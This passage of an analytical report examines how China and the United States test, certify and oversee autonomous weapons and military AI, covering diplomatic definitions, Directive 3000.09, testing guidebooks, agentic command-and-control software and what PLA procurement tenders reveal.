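Two shorter texts do not mention testing: the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) and the *Working paper* (2025), which China submitted to the CCW that November.

### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

In its 2022 paper, China proposed that countries prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five traits of unacceptable weapons, which it had used to define lethal autonomous weapons in an April 2018 working paper.

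| Trait | China's description, shortened | What testers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload | Inspect the warhead |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Record when operators can intervene and when they do |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | Order it to stop in the middle of a mission |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Place civilian objects in its path and count the attacks |
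| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Compare its behavior with written limits, if there are any |

In its 2022 paper, China supports a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads the characteristics as cumulative, so a weapon missing even one may be allowed with "appropriate" human involvement. On this reading, a weapon that killed indiscriminately and learned beyond anyone's expectations would fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch.

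Such a weapon would not be acceptable either. China requires acceptable weapons to stay under human control, let people suspend them at any time, and comply with the laws of war, including distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain). The weapon with the off switch fails on distinction, so it belongs to neither category, and the paper does not explain how it should be treated.

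According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, seven European countries wanted in 2022 to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Their ban would cover an uncontrollable weapon that reliably attacked only tanks, but China's would not, because such a weapon would not be indiscriminate.

The paper is also inconsistent about reconnaissance. China argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concerns, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. Yet the paper lists observation as a link in that chain. If a drone's camera software marks a bus as an armored vehicle and a gun crew fires at it, the software has contributed to any deaths. A risk-based scheme that put all reconnaissance drones in the lowest tier would require too little testing of that software.

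### Stopping a weapon

One successful stop order shows that a weapon lacks the third trait, because there is then at least one way to terminate its operation. Showing that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" is much harder. If a drone obeyed all 299 stop orders in a test, the result would support only a failure rate below 1 in 100, and no number of trials can show that the drone will always obey.

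The requirement also needs a limit on how long a stop order can take to work. If a missile flies at 900 meters per second and a stop order takes three seconds to reach it and take effect, nobody can stop the missile during the last 2.7 kilometers of its flight. A test base could easily measure the delay, but someone would have to decide how much is acceptable.

Jamming makes it harder to suspend an attack, because an enemy can block the order. A developer could program a drone to break off its attack whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy could stop every attack with a jammer. If the drone continues instead, people can't always suspend it. China does not indicate in its papers which option it prefers.

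### Control and lawful targeting

Testers can count how often an operator could have intervened, but an operator can have the chance to intervene without exercising control. Testers could check for control by planting errors in the system's recommendations. If the system recommends 200 targets, including ten planted errors, and the operator approves all 200, the operator is exercising little control.

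Tests can partly determine whether a weapon kills indiscriminately. A weapon that attacks 3 of 100 civilian trucks is not indiscriminate in the literal sense, but a commander may still consider it too dangerous to use. Testers can measure this rate, but an authority has to set the acceptable limit.

Proportionality is harder to score because there is no independent measure of how much civilian harm is excessive. Testers could compare a system's choices with those of military lawyers, but expert judgment can distort this score, as it does in threat assessment. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, China wrote that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing law is adequate for these weapons, including whether they can discriminate between targets and make proportional decisions on a battlefield.

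### Weapons that evolve

To have the evolution trait, a weapon must learn by itself through contact with its surroundings, and its abilities must grow beyond what people expected. If a firm retrains a drone's network on pictures of snowy scenes and releases a new version, the trait does not apply, because the drone has not learned by itself. A drone that adjusts its own network in flight meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

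Testers can check whether a system has exceeded expectations only if the developer writes those expectations down before fielding. Suppose the developer writes that a drone may change its route and fly between 100 and 500 meters up, but may not change its list of targets. If the drone learns to fly at 60 meters to avoid radar, it has exceeded expectations. If the developer writes only that the drone should get better at its missions, almost nothing it learns could exceed expectations.

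A board could also let 59 copies of the drone learn through simulated missions before approving it. If all 59 stayed within the written limits, that would be good evidence that at least 95 percent of copies would do so in similar missions. The drones would learn different things when facing a real enemy, so units would have to repeat the check in service.

The trait does not cover a drone whose own learning makes its recognition worse, for example on sand, because its abilities have not expanded.

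The PLA's own configuration rules are stricter on this point than China's diplomatic category. Under GJB 3206B, upgrading an algorithm model after fielding approval is a special-class change, regardless of the upgrade's expected effect. A 2026 PLA Daily commentary described agents that would keep learning in combat, and the diplomatic category would not rule them out as long as an operator could stop them.

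### Binding rules, summits and votes

China's position on a treaty has shifted several times. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol, according to Lawfare, but its April 2018 working paper did not repeat that support. Days later, on April 13, its delegation announced that China wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed the announcement and added China to its list of countries calling for a ban.

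CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reported that China's proposed ban on lethal autonomous weapons was "limited to use only". The PLA could still have developed and tested them under such a ban. On the day China made the proposal, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. By October 2024, China wanted a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe".

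Outside the CCW, the Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the documents from Seoul in September 2024 or from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña document.

China has not endorsed the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy either. The declaration is non-binding but more specific about testing than any of China's papers. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. It also calls on states to check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning, which would catch the drone that gets worse on sand.

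China's absence from the declaration is not evidence that it objects to testing. In its 2025 white paper, China rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules from "certain country blocs" and prefers norms negotiated through the UN. The passage covers space and cyberspace as well as AI, and does not name the declaration.

However, China has not always voted for UN resolutions on the subject. In December 2023 it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4, but it later submitted its views as the resolution requested. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general on December 24, 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). China's April 2025 submission responded to that resolution.

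The latest meeting was the CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says China was among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That phrase could cover anything from sponsoring a treaty to not blocking one. According to the US, as relayed in the same article, Xi and President Trump discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

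The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on the last night Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the draft. Countries will instead "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). China therefore has no new international duty to test its weapons in any particular way.

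### Real commitments or general language

There is a reasonable case for taking the papers seriously, because China's position in them is specific enough to violate. China has called for human control in nearly all of them since 2021, and has twice specified that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time. If the PLA fielded an attack drone that nobody could stop, it would contradict that position.

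China may also be sincere about the narrow definition. Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not consider it narrow, because they thought rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in the United States.

Diplomatic texts seldom contain test procedures, and governments have good reasons to keep thresholds secret. If China announced how much jamming a missile seeker must withstand, an enemy would know how strong a jammer to build. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which China wants to use as a model, has no test procedures either. But engineers can measure a laser's power and work out what it would do to an eye, while they have no comparable way to predict whether a weapon will learn something unexpected.

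The skeptical reading fits the texts better on testing. Most sentences are about what "countries" should do, and China's 2022 paper leaves each country to choose "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism". None of the papers provides for outside verification. They also set no minimum standard of reliability, so a country could follow all this advice and still field an unreliable recognition model.

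Other governments have been somewhat more specific. In the same United Nations report, a group of 16 CCW parties describes a draft protocol that would require "rigorous testing" and limit the complexity of data processing so that people can understand and predict what a weapon does. It would also ban autonomous weapons whose operation nobody can predict or explain. This ban would affect far more neural networks than China's five traits would.

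### From a diplomatic phrase to a PLA requirement

The best evidence of a link would be a GJB or a Central Military Commission order that turned one of these phrases into a requirement that a test base could measure. For suspension "at any time", it might require a drone to break off an attack within two seconds of an order in all of 299 trials, including some under jamming. A contract with the same clause would show that one project had to meet the requirement, and a test report would show that somebody had checked, but no such document appears to be public.

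Similar wording is much weaker evidence. Chinese officials also use "safe, reliable and controllable" for civilian AI, so a PLA document could contain the phrase without having taken it from the diplomatic papers.

Timing can also suggest a link between China's diplomatic papers and PLA testing where there may be none. China called for better assessment of military AI in December 2021, and Xi signed the PLA's test and appraisal regulations about two months later, but work on the 56-article regulations had presumably begun well before December. Stronger evidence of a link would be a test requirement that appeared after a diplomatic paper and cited it, or a Defense Ministry statement naming the office that checks whether operators can stop the PLA's autonomous weapons.

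## How Chinese methods compare with US assurance practice

The United States publishes the full text of its policy directive on autonomous weapons, while China has released only a short notice about its 2022 test and appraisal regulations. The directive and the regulations set out what each military must do, so they are the documents to compare on requirements. The Pentagon also publishes advice for testers, and the nearest Chinese equivalents are CICC's voluntary group standards. Comparing the US directive with a CICC standard would make China look lax, because nobody in the PLA has to follow the standard.

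### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen. For example, a missile sent against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

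The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare pointed out in 2023, but it requires extra review for some. Those weapons need approval before formal development from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

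Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirement for realistic testing.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance drone would not need this review even if a gun crew fired at whatever its camera software marked as a tank. China's 2022 working paper has a similar gap because it treats reconnaissance drones as harmless.

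Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify that testers assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They also check for a completed legal review, trained operators, and protection against tampering. The weapon must finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more instructions.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" on these points but doesn't quantify it. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the office of the under secretary for research. One set of reviewers could therefore demand far more trials than another, a weakness that CICC's testing standard shares.

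### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it. US law requires it to notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public.

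The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI rigorously. It calls for standardized test methods for national security AI within 120 days. It also bars companies from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to an AI system that troops depend on. This provision resembles the PLA's rule on fixed configurations.

The White House wants the directive reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews would let the Pentagon respond quickly to new technology, but a weapon that takes six years to develop could be subject to several versions of the rules.

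### The 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice, mainly to government test teams that are independent of the developer. It covers military systems that act in the physical world, whether their behavior comes from training or from complex rules. Chinese test engineers would recognize many of the difficulties it lists, such as untestable requirements and "black box" components whose performance in untested situations is unknown.

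One of its methods is continuous testing, which means testing each new version during development instead of waiting for a finished prototype. If a drone starts missing tanks in snow with the seventh version, engineers know to examine that version's changes first.

Continuous testing can also make a weak system look good. Suppose a version that succeeds just under 95 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing a 59-trial test. If a developer tries 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). An appraiser should therefore run new trials on the selected version and ignore the result that got it selected.

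The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, which pairs a monitor with a backup controller and also appears in CICC's functional safety standard. The directive already requires limits on when and where a system may operate. The guidebook adds task-based certification, which normally means approving a system for one task at a time. For example, a drone might be approved to patrol open water by day but need further trials before it could patrol a harbor at night.

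Simulation and live trials are iterative, so a team can return to the simulator after a field trial. This is closer to parallel testing than to CICC's fixed sequence of stages, though parallel testing usually links the virtual and physical sites more tightly.

The guidebook combines evidence from a system's whole life, from early models to tests after acceptance, and recommends organizing it in assurance cases. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but only if the evidence comes from the same version of the system. Suppose a drone completes 59 flights without a failure, 40 of them before its last retraining. Only the last 19 tested the current version, and they support a success rate of about 85 percent, compared with the 95 percent that all 59 would support.

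### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office outside the armed services. The president appoints the director, and the Senate must confirm the choice. By law, a major weapons program normally cannot go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on its operational tests.

For autonomous weapons, the directive also requires the office to approve the operational test plans of major programs, evaluate whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for rigorous testing, and set standards for collecting data after fielding.

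In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous staff. The order aimed to remove redundant work but could not change the duties the law gives the office. If the office is still about that size, each person has about twice as much to oversee, while the Pentagon is trying to buy many more autonomous systems.

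Even after the cut, the US office has an independence that public Chinese rules do not provide, because its director is not responsible for any weapons program. In China, the military's purchasing side organizes the final tests, and its officials may want a project to succeed because they ordered it.

### AI agents in command and control

The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and the directive covers only weapon systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Such software can influence who gets attacked without firing anything. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat software that chooses targets and the timing of strikes as a weapon system in its own right.

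*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods can support confidence in such agents. Drawing on expert interviews and a review of 240 documented testing practices, it identifies eight assumptions underlying those methods and concludes that agents weaken all eight.

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
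|---|---|
| Testers can bound the system's behavior | The agent finds its own way to a goal |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections are fixed | It may pick up new tools or helper agents in service |
| Its behavior is repeatable | Small variations build up over many steps |
| Test evidence stays current | Its memory grows after the test |
| Its objectives are stable | They may shift under operational pressure |
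| Tests of the parts apply to the whole | Agents that each work well may conflict when combined |
| People can supervise it | It may act too fast or too opaquely for an operator to follow |

Repeatability is a good example because agents work in long chains of steps. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, a chain of 20 steps is right only 82 percent of the time. Testing single answers would not reveal this, and an agent that checks its own work could do better than that, so testers have to score whole chains.

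Neither country's rules on system changes fully cover agents with memory. GJB 3206B and most of the directive's retesting rules apply when somebody changes the system, but an agent that remembers earlier operations may behave differently even if nobody has updated it. The directive partly addresses this by requiring developers of autonomous weapons to monitor changes in data, environment and use, but an agent that only advises commanders may fall outside that requirement.

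Richard and colleagues do not think current methods justify broad claims, such as that an agent will give commanders sound advice, but they think mature enough methods could support narrower ones. A developer might show, for instance, that an agent can plan fuel deliveries in one region using five named databases and cannot send an order without approval. The test results would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining risk.

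The study is a review, so it provides evidence about what test methods assume but does not measure how often agents fail. It also defers the question of how well people can supervise agents. It excludes ordinary machine learning, so its conclusions do not apply directly to a drone's image classifier.

### The two countries question by question

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | Senior officials, twice, for autonomous weapons that are not exempt | The PLA, through state appraisal and fielding approval, with no separate autonomy review known |
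| What must be shown? | Realistic performance against an adaptive enemy, limits on engagements, legality | Performance to specification, then usefulness in near-combat conditions |
| What happens after retraining? | New tests, and a new senior review if the difference is substantial | A special-class change, usually with a targeted state appraisal |
| How do operators qualify? | The service certifies their training | No equivalent public rule known for autonomous weapons |
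| Who is independent of the developer? | Government testers, with an oversight office outside the services | PLA testers, under the military's purchasing side |
| What is public? | The directive and guidebook, but few details of reviews | A notice about the regulations, some standards, and few rulings |

The rules on retraining have different triggers. The PLA's rule applies to an algorithm upgrade of any size, so a developer can't easily avoid it by calling a change minor. An American weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. But new missions, surroundings, targets and enemy countermeasures also count under the American rule.

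After a weapon is changed, US testers check whether it has any new operating states (searching, tracking and attacking are typical states). If the possible transitions between states have changed, the whole weapon may need another operational test. This check works well for an update that lets a drone attack after losing its radio link, because the update adds a transition. But a retrained network may start treating a picture of a bus as a reason to attack while the drone's states and transitions stay the same, and testers who compared only those would miss the change.

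The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data to correct unintended behavior. The PLA's rules put more weight on keeping the configuration fixed. Quick retraining is of limited use if retesting is slow. For example, if a firm retrains a network in two days and a range can run three test flights a day, 59 flights without a failure take another 20 days.

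The United States has a clearer public requirement for operators than China does, but no mature way to measure whether training works. The services must certify that operators learned to exercise judgment over the use of force, and reviewers check that trained operators can understand the controls. However, the guidebook describes measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together as not yet mature. A certified operator could still approve every error planted in a test.

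### What Chinese authors borrow

Chinese engineers have openly borrowed from the United States for their military software standard, their autonomy levels for drones and their list of obstacles to swarm testing. The 2020 review that identified four gaps in Chinese swarm testing also used the United States as its benchmark.

They have also criticized ALFUS and changed what they borrowed, for example by reworking the ten American autonomy levels. CICC goes further than the Pentagon in combining many measurements into grades and index scores. The American guidebook puts more emphasis on certifying separate tasks and estimating risks, so a strong result on one task is less likely to hide a weak result on another.

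Similar methods are not always evidence of copying. CICC issued its testing standard in the same month that the guidebook appeared, so it is very unlikely to have taken the staged trials from the guidebook. British industry has long used safety cases, and parallel testing originated in China.

### Whether China will cut corners

The White House memorandum says America's competitors are using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it does not name China or cite a case.

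There are some grounds for suspicion. GJB 3206B allows equipment with unresolved problems to be fielded on a restricted or trial basis, and contest organizers pledge to fast-track promising technology. The strongest evidence concerns corruption. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu for taking and paying bribes. From 2017 to 2022 he had run the Equipment Development Department, which issues the GJBs. The public announcement did not accuse him of faking or skipping a test.

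The PLA's written rules on trials and algorithm upgrades suggest that it takes testing seriously, and many of the Chinese writers in the CSET study worried about fielding systems that nobody could trust. The PLA has reason to test carefully, since an unreliable weapon may hit friendly troops or fail in the PLA's first war in decades.

The claim is plausible for particular projects, but public evidence does not support it as a description of Chinese policy. To confirm it, an outsider would need something like a test report showing failures and an order to field the weapon anyway.

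### Whether US practice is settled and followed

The United States has had a public directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. But the rules are in flux, and people disagree about their basic terms, as Tan (2026) argued in July in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The disagreement matters because a weapon that counts as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review.

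Pressure for speed is growing too. A week after the White House ordered the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause them. The Pentagon has since moved to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

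The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials will ask Congress to give the command special acquisition powers. Faster buying need not mean less testing, since the directive requires realistic tests however the Pentagon buys a weapon. But a test team with a fixed deadline may have to choose between running fewer trials and reporting late.

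Earlier this year the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered the models too unreliable. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures and wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in a fully autonomous weapon.

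Outsiders can't easily tell how well the Pentagon follows its directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still disclosing little when the senator wrote his letter. None of this shows that officials have skipped a required review. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, which gives lawmakers a way to check even when the public can't. China has no publicly known equivalent of this requirement.

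## How far open sources show actual certification practice

Outsiders have to learn how the PLA certifies autonomous systems from documents that Chinese organizations published for other reasons, such as finding a supplier or promoting a product. The best evidence would be a signed appraisal ruling together with its test report, but none appears to be public for a learning-enabled weapon.

### What each kind of source can prove

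The table ranks the available sources roughly by how much they can show about practice.

| Source | Sound inference | Tempting but unsound inference |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | A unit wanted a product or service on these terms | A supplier delivered it and it passed |
| Regulations and public GJBs | The PLA has a formal approval process with these steps | Every fielded system went through every step |
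| Contest reports | These machines attempted these tasks | The winner was good enough to field |
| Titles of restricted standards | A written standard on the subject exists | It covers learned functions, and suppliers meet it |
| Journal papers | The researchers know the problem and have proposed or tried a method | Their institution's test base uses the method |
| Group standards | The drafting organizations agreed on a text | Appraisal boards apply it |
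| Parades and demonstrations | The PLA or a firm wants people to see this machine | The machine has passed appraisal and works as described |

The ranking depends on the question. Regulations, for example, are the best source on who decides. Procurement notices come first here because a unit writes them for a particular purchase, and a supplier who ignores them can lose the contract. A journal author loses much less if nobody uses the proposed method.

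Claims can also grow stronger as one source repeats another. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA is "testing" AI for unmanned combat vehicles and other uses. The underlying documents are procurement requests, which show what the PLA wanted to buy.

### What 9,000 requests show

For CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

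The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. It leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons, so the systems that matter most for certification are largely missing.

A few requests did concern testing. One called for four models that detect deepfakes (faked video or images of people) and three benchmark datasets for such detectors. If one supplier made both, the buyer would need deepfakes from another source to check the detectors' scores. Other requests were for tools to test encryption.

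Some requests set very demanding figures. One called for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 30 million captures without an error. At one capture per second, a camera would take almost a year to make that many, unless testers replayed stored footage at high speed. Many requests allow only three to six months for the whole project, so a buyer might well have to rely on the supplier's own figure.

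Probasco and colleagues take the short deadlines and small budgets as signs of experimentation. Such projects may never reach state appraisal, so the absence of appraisal terms from the requests would not be surprising. The researchers also say they do not know whether the requests led to workable systems or how those systems performed in tests.

Contract awards provide somewhat stronger evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, involving 1,560 organizations. Dividing these by the 9,000 requests would not give a reliable success rate, because the PLA may announce a purchase first as an intention and later as a tender, and an award from early 2023 may answer a request from 2022. An award also comes before delivery, so it can't show that the product passed its tests.

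The risk of corruption is another reason not to treat a completed contract as proof of sound testing. The Star's *China’s military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption* (2025) reports that the PLA publicly asked for information on irregularities in air force procurement, including in how officials evaluated purchases and how suppliers carried out contracts. The appeal does not show that anyone faked a test.

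In an October 2025 review carried by the Taipei Times, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could not verify every tender cited in a study of DeepSeek's military use by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. It also could not determine whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. These gaps don't mean the tenders were false, but the tenders alone don't establish that the equipment exists.

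### Tenders for testing

The public tender closest to certification is for a cybersecurity evaluation. In *某成像探测系统网络安全评估* (2026), the PLA's National University of Defense Technology sought a contractor to evaluate an imaging system within 30 days. The contractor would review the system's documents and code, scan it for weaknesses and attack it as a hacker might. After the faults were fixed, the contractor would repeat the tests at the same scale to check that the repairs had not caused new problems.

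The contractor would also help prepare the report for the design-finalization review (定型审查), a formal step toward approval. This is good evidence that the university intended to use an outside contractor to prepare for such a review, but not that the review examined any learned function. An imaging system's resistance to hacking does not establish that it can classify objects correctly, such as by distinguishing buses from tanks.

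The tender names two documents on cybersecurity testing, TE-BECF-001-2021 for military equipment and ZSG/T-WLAQ-001-2025 for defense products. It shows that a buyer told a supplier to follow these documents, not just that they exist. A similar tender that named a standard for recognition accuracy would be much better evidence on AI. If it also required full retesting after every repair, it would establish how much retesting that contract required after retraining.

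A tender that cites a military standard is not necessarily for a weapon. In an April 2024 software tender, the same university told suppliers to follow GJB/Z 102A-2012, a guide to designing safe military software. The other requirements included opening static pages within one second and supporting at least 1,000 simultaneous users, which would suit an ordinary information system.

Product names can mislead too. In a December 2022 tender, the university sought a "big data validation service environment" consisting of 20 servers and a platform for developing AI. Each server needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory for running trained models. The word "validation" does not show whether the university wanted the equipment to check a target-recognition network, as a test base might, or to try out research software, as a laboratory might.

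CSET's survey of contests includes an AI challenge platform that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Aerospace Information Research Institute was the leading candidate to build. The platform could compare algorithms under equal conditions, but the PLA's notice does not connect it to appraisal.

Xi'an Jiaotong University, a civilian institution, issued a procurement notice for a field-trial site, *试验场地使用及综合保障服务* ("Test Site Use and Comprehensive Support Services"). It wanted 60 days' use of an urban area at least 5 kilometers deep, with buildings, streets, underground spaces and low-altitude airspace. The supplier had to set up cover and dummies, provide 200 person-days of labor, and hold a security clearance for weapons research and production. The price limit was 1.4 million yuan.

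These terms suggest that the university was preparing a sensitive trial, probably with a defense connection. But the university does not name the system, and its acceptance terms cover the site and services, not the performance of whatever it planned to test there, so they do not establish that the PLA was certifying drones for urban combat.

### One vehicle on display and another on paper

The state-owned defense company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle, in February 2025. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. On the vehicle's performance, Reuters reports only claims, and does not specify the terrain, the number of runs or how often a person had to take over. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about its military use of DeepSeek.

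Official reports of demonstrations can be just as vague. In *China's military looks for new drones and intelligent vehicles*, Liu describes a state television report on an event where the PLA's logistics force inspected new equipment from hundreds of arms makers and "assessed" its performance. The broadcast didn't give the place or date, and "assessed" could mean anything from officers watching a short flight to engineers measuring dozens of runs.

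Documents on a less prominent vehicle contain more information about testing. In *基于猛士平台的无人车辆系统* (2024), the National University of Defense Technology sought one unmanned vehicle for research and teaching, with a budget of 4.4 million yuan. The vehicle would use a six-wheeled Dongfeng Mengshi chassis and carry a microwave device, supplied by the university, for use against small drones.

| Function | Requirement |
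|---|---|
| Finding a DJI Phantom 4 drone by radar | At least 4 kilometers away |
| Following the planned path | Within 0.5 meters |
| Top speed when driving itself | At least 30 kilometers per hour |
| Detecting vehicles and pedestrians | At least 25 meters away |
| Emergency stopping | At least three methods |
| Driving itself under "denied" conditions | Required, with no figure |
| Recognizing targets with its camera | Required, with no figure |

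The numbers are useful, but a vehicle with a top speed of 50 kilometers per hour and a detection range of 25 meters would meet both requirements and could still hit a pedestrian. Assuming a half-second reaction time and braking of 4 meters per second squared on gravel, it would need 31 meters to stop from 50 kilometers per hour, the speed reported for the P60. From 30 kilometers per hour, it would stop in about 13 meters, well within its detection range.

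Testers have more discretion over the functions that have no figures. "Denied" conditions probably include jammed satellite navigation, but the university does not specify how long the jamming should last or how far the vehicle may drift. It also sets no required accuracy for target recognition. Under the general rule, testers should measure technical figures and check functions by testing or trial use. A lenient tester might therefore pass a camera that recognized one drone on a clear afternoon.

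Under the tender, the two sides would review the design within 30 days of the contract. They would agree on an acceptance outline and carry out factory acceptance within 60 days. Final acceptance would follow within 90 days at a site the university chooses. The supplier would get 30 percent of the price at the start, 65 percent after acceptance and the last 5 percent after a three-year warranty.

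Holding back most of the money gives the university leverage if the vehicle performs badly. But the test outline and the factory acceptance are due by the same date, so the two sides could decide how to test the vehicle after the supplier knows what the vehicle can do. This weakness matters most for the functions for which the tender gives no figures.

The safety and reliability terms cite GJB 900 and GJB 450 as design guides but do not show that anyone would audit the finished vehicle against either standard. The supplier could offer certificates and test reports from other organizations, but they would count only if the university accepted them.

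On acceptance, the tender gives only this plan. It was issued before the contract, so it cannot show who won, what the final acceptance outline contained, or whether the vehicle passed. It also lacks the test routes, number of runs, weather and failures. Even a signed acceptance report would show only that the university had accepted one research vehicle. The PLA would still have to approve the type for service.

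### Barriers to seeing more

Under the contract, the vehicle's supplier may not give third parties any information about the project, and anyone who wants to publish something needs written consent from the university's project leader. The supplier would need permission to advertise that the vehicle had completed 300 faultless runs, and a failure would be just as hard for outsiders to discover.

Self-censorship affects the journals, as Bresnick warned in 2024. An author may be free to publish a formula for scoring drones but unwilling to report that a particular drone scored badly. The journals would then contain many methods and few results, even if test bases used the methods every week.

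Financial incentives can lead writers to understate or overstate progress. Researchers seeking grants have reason to describe a field as underdeveloped, and those reporting on finished projects have reason to praise the results. Companies also write to attract customers. Landship Information Technology, which integrates AI into military vehicles, claimed rapid target identification in a white paper that Reuters described as promoting its services.

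Xi'an Technological University reported that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if it is true, the speed is useful only if the assessments are good, and the reported figures don't measure their quality.

Access to Chinese sources has narrowed as well. In March 2023, the journal database CNKI notified universities abroad that it would suspend some services from April 1, including those for dissertations and conference proceedings, citing China's rules on sending data abroad. Dissertations can be especially useful because students often describe equipment and failed experiments in more detail than a journal article has room for.

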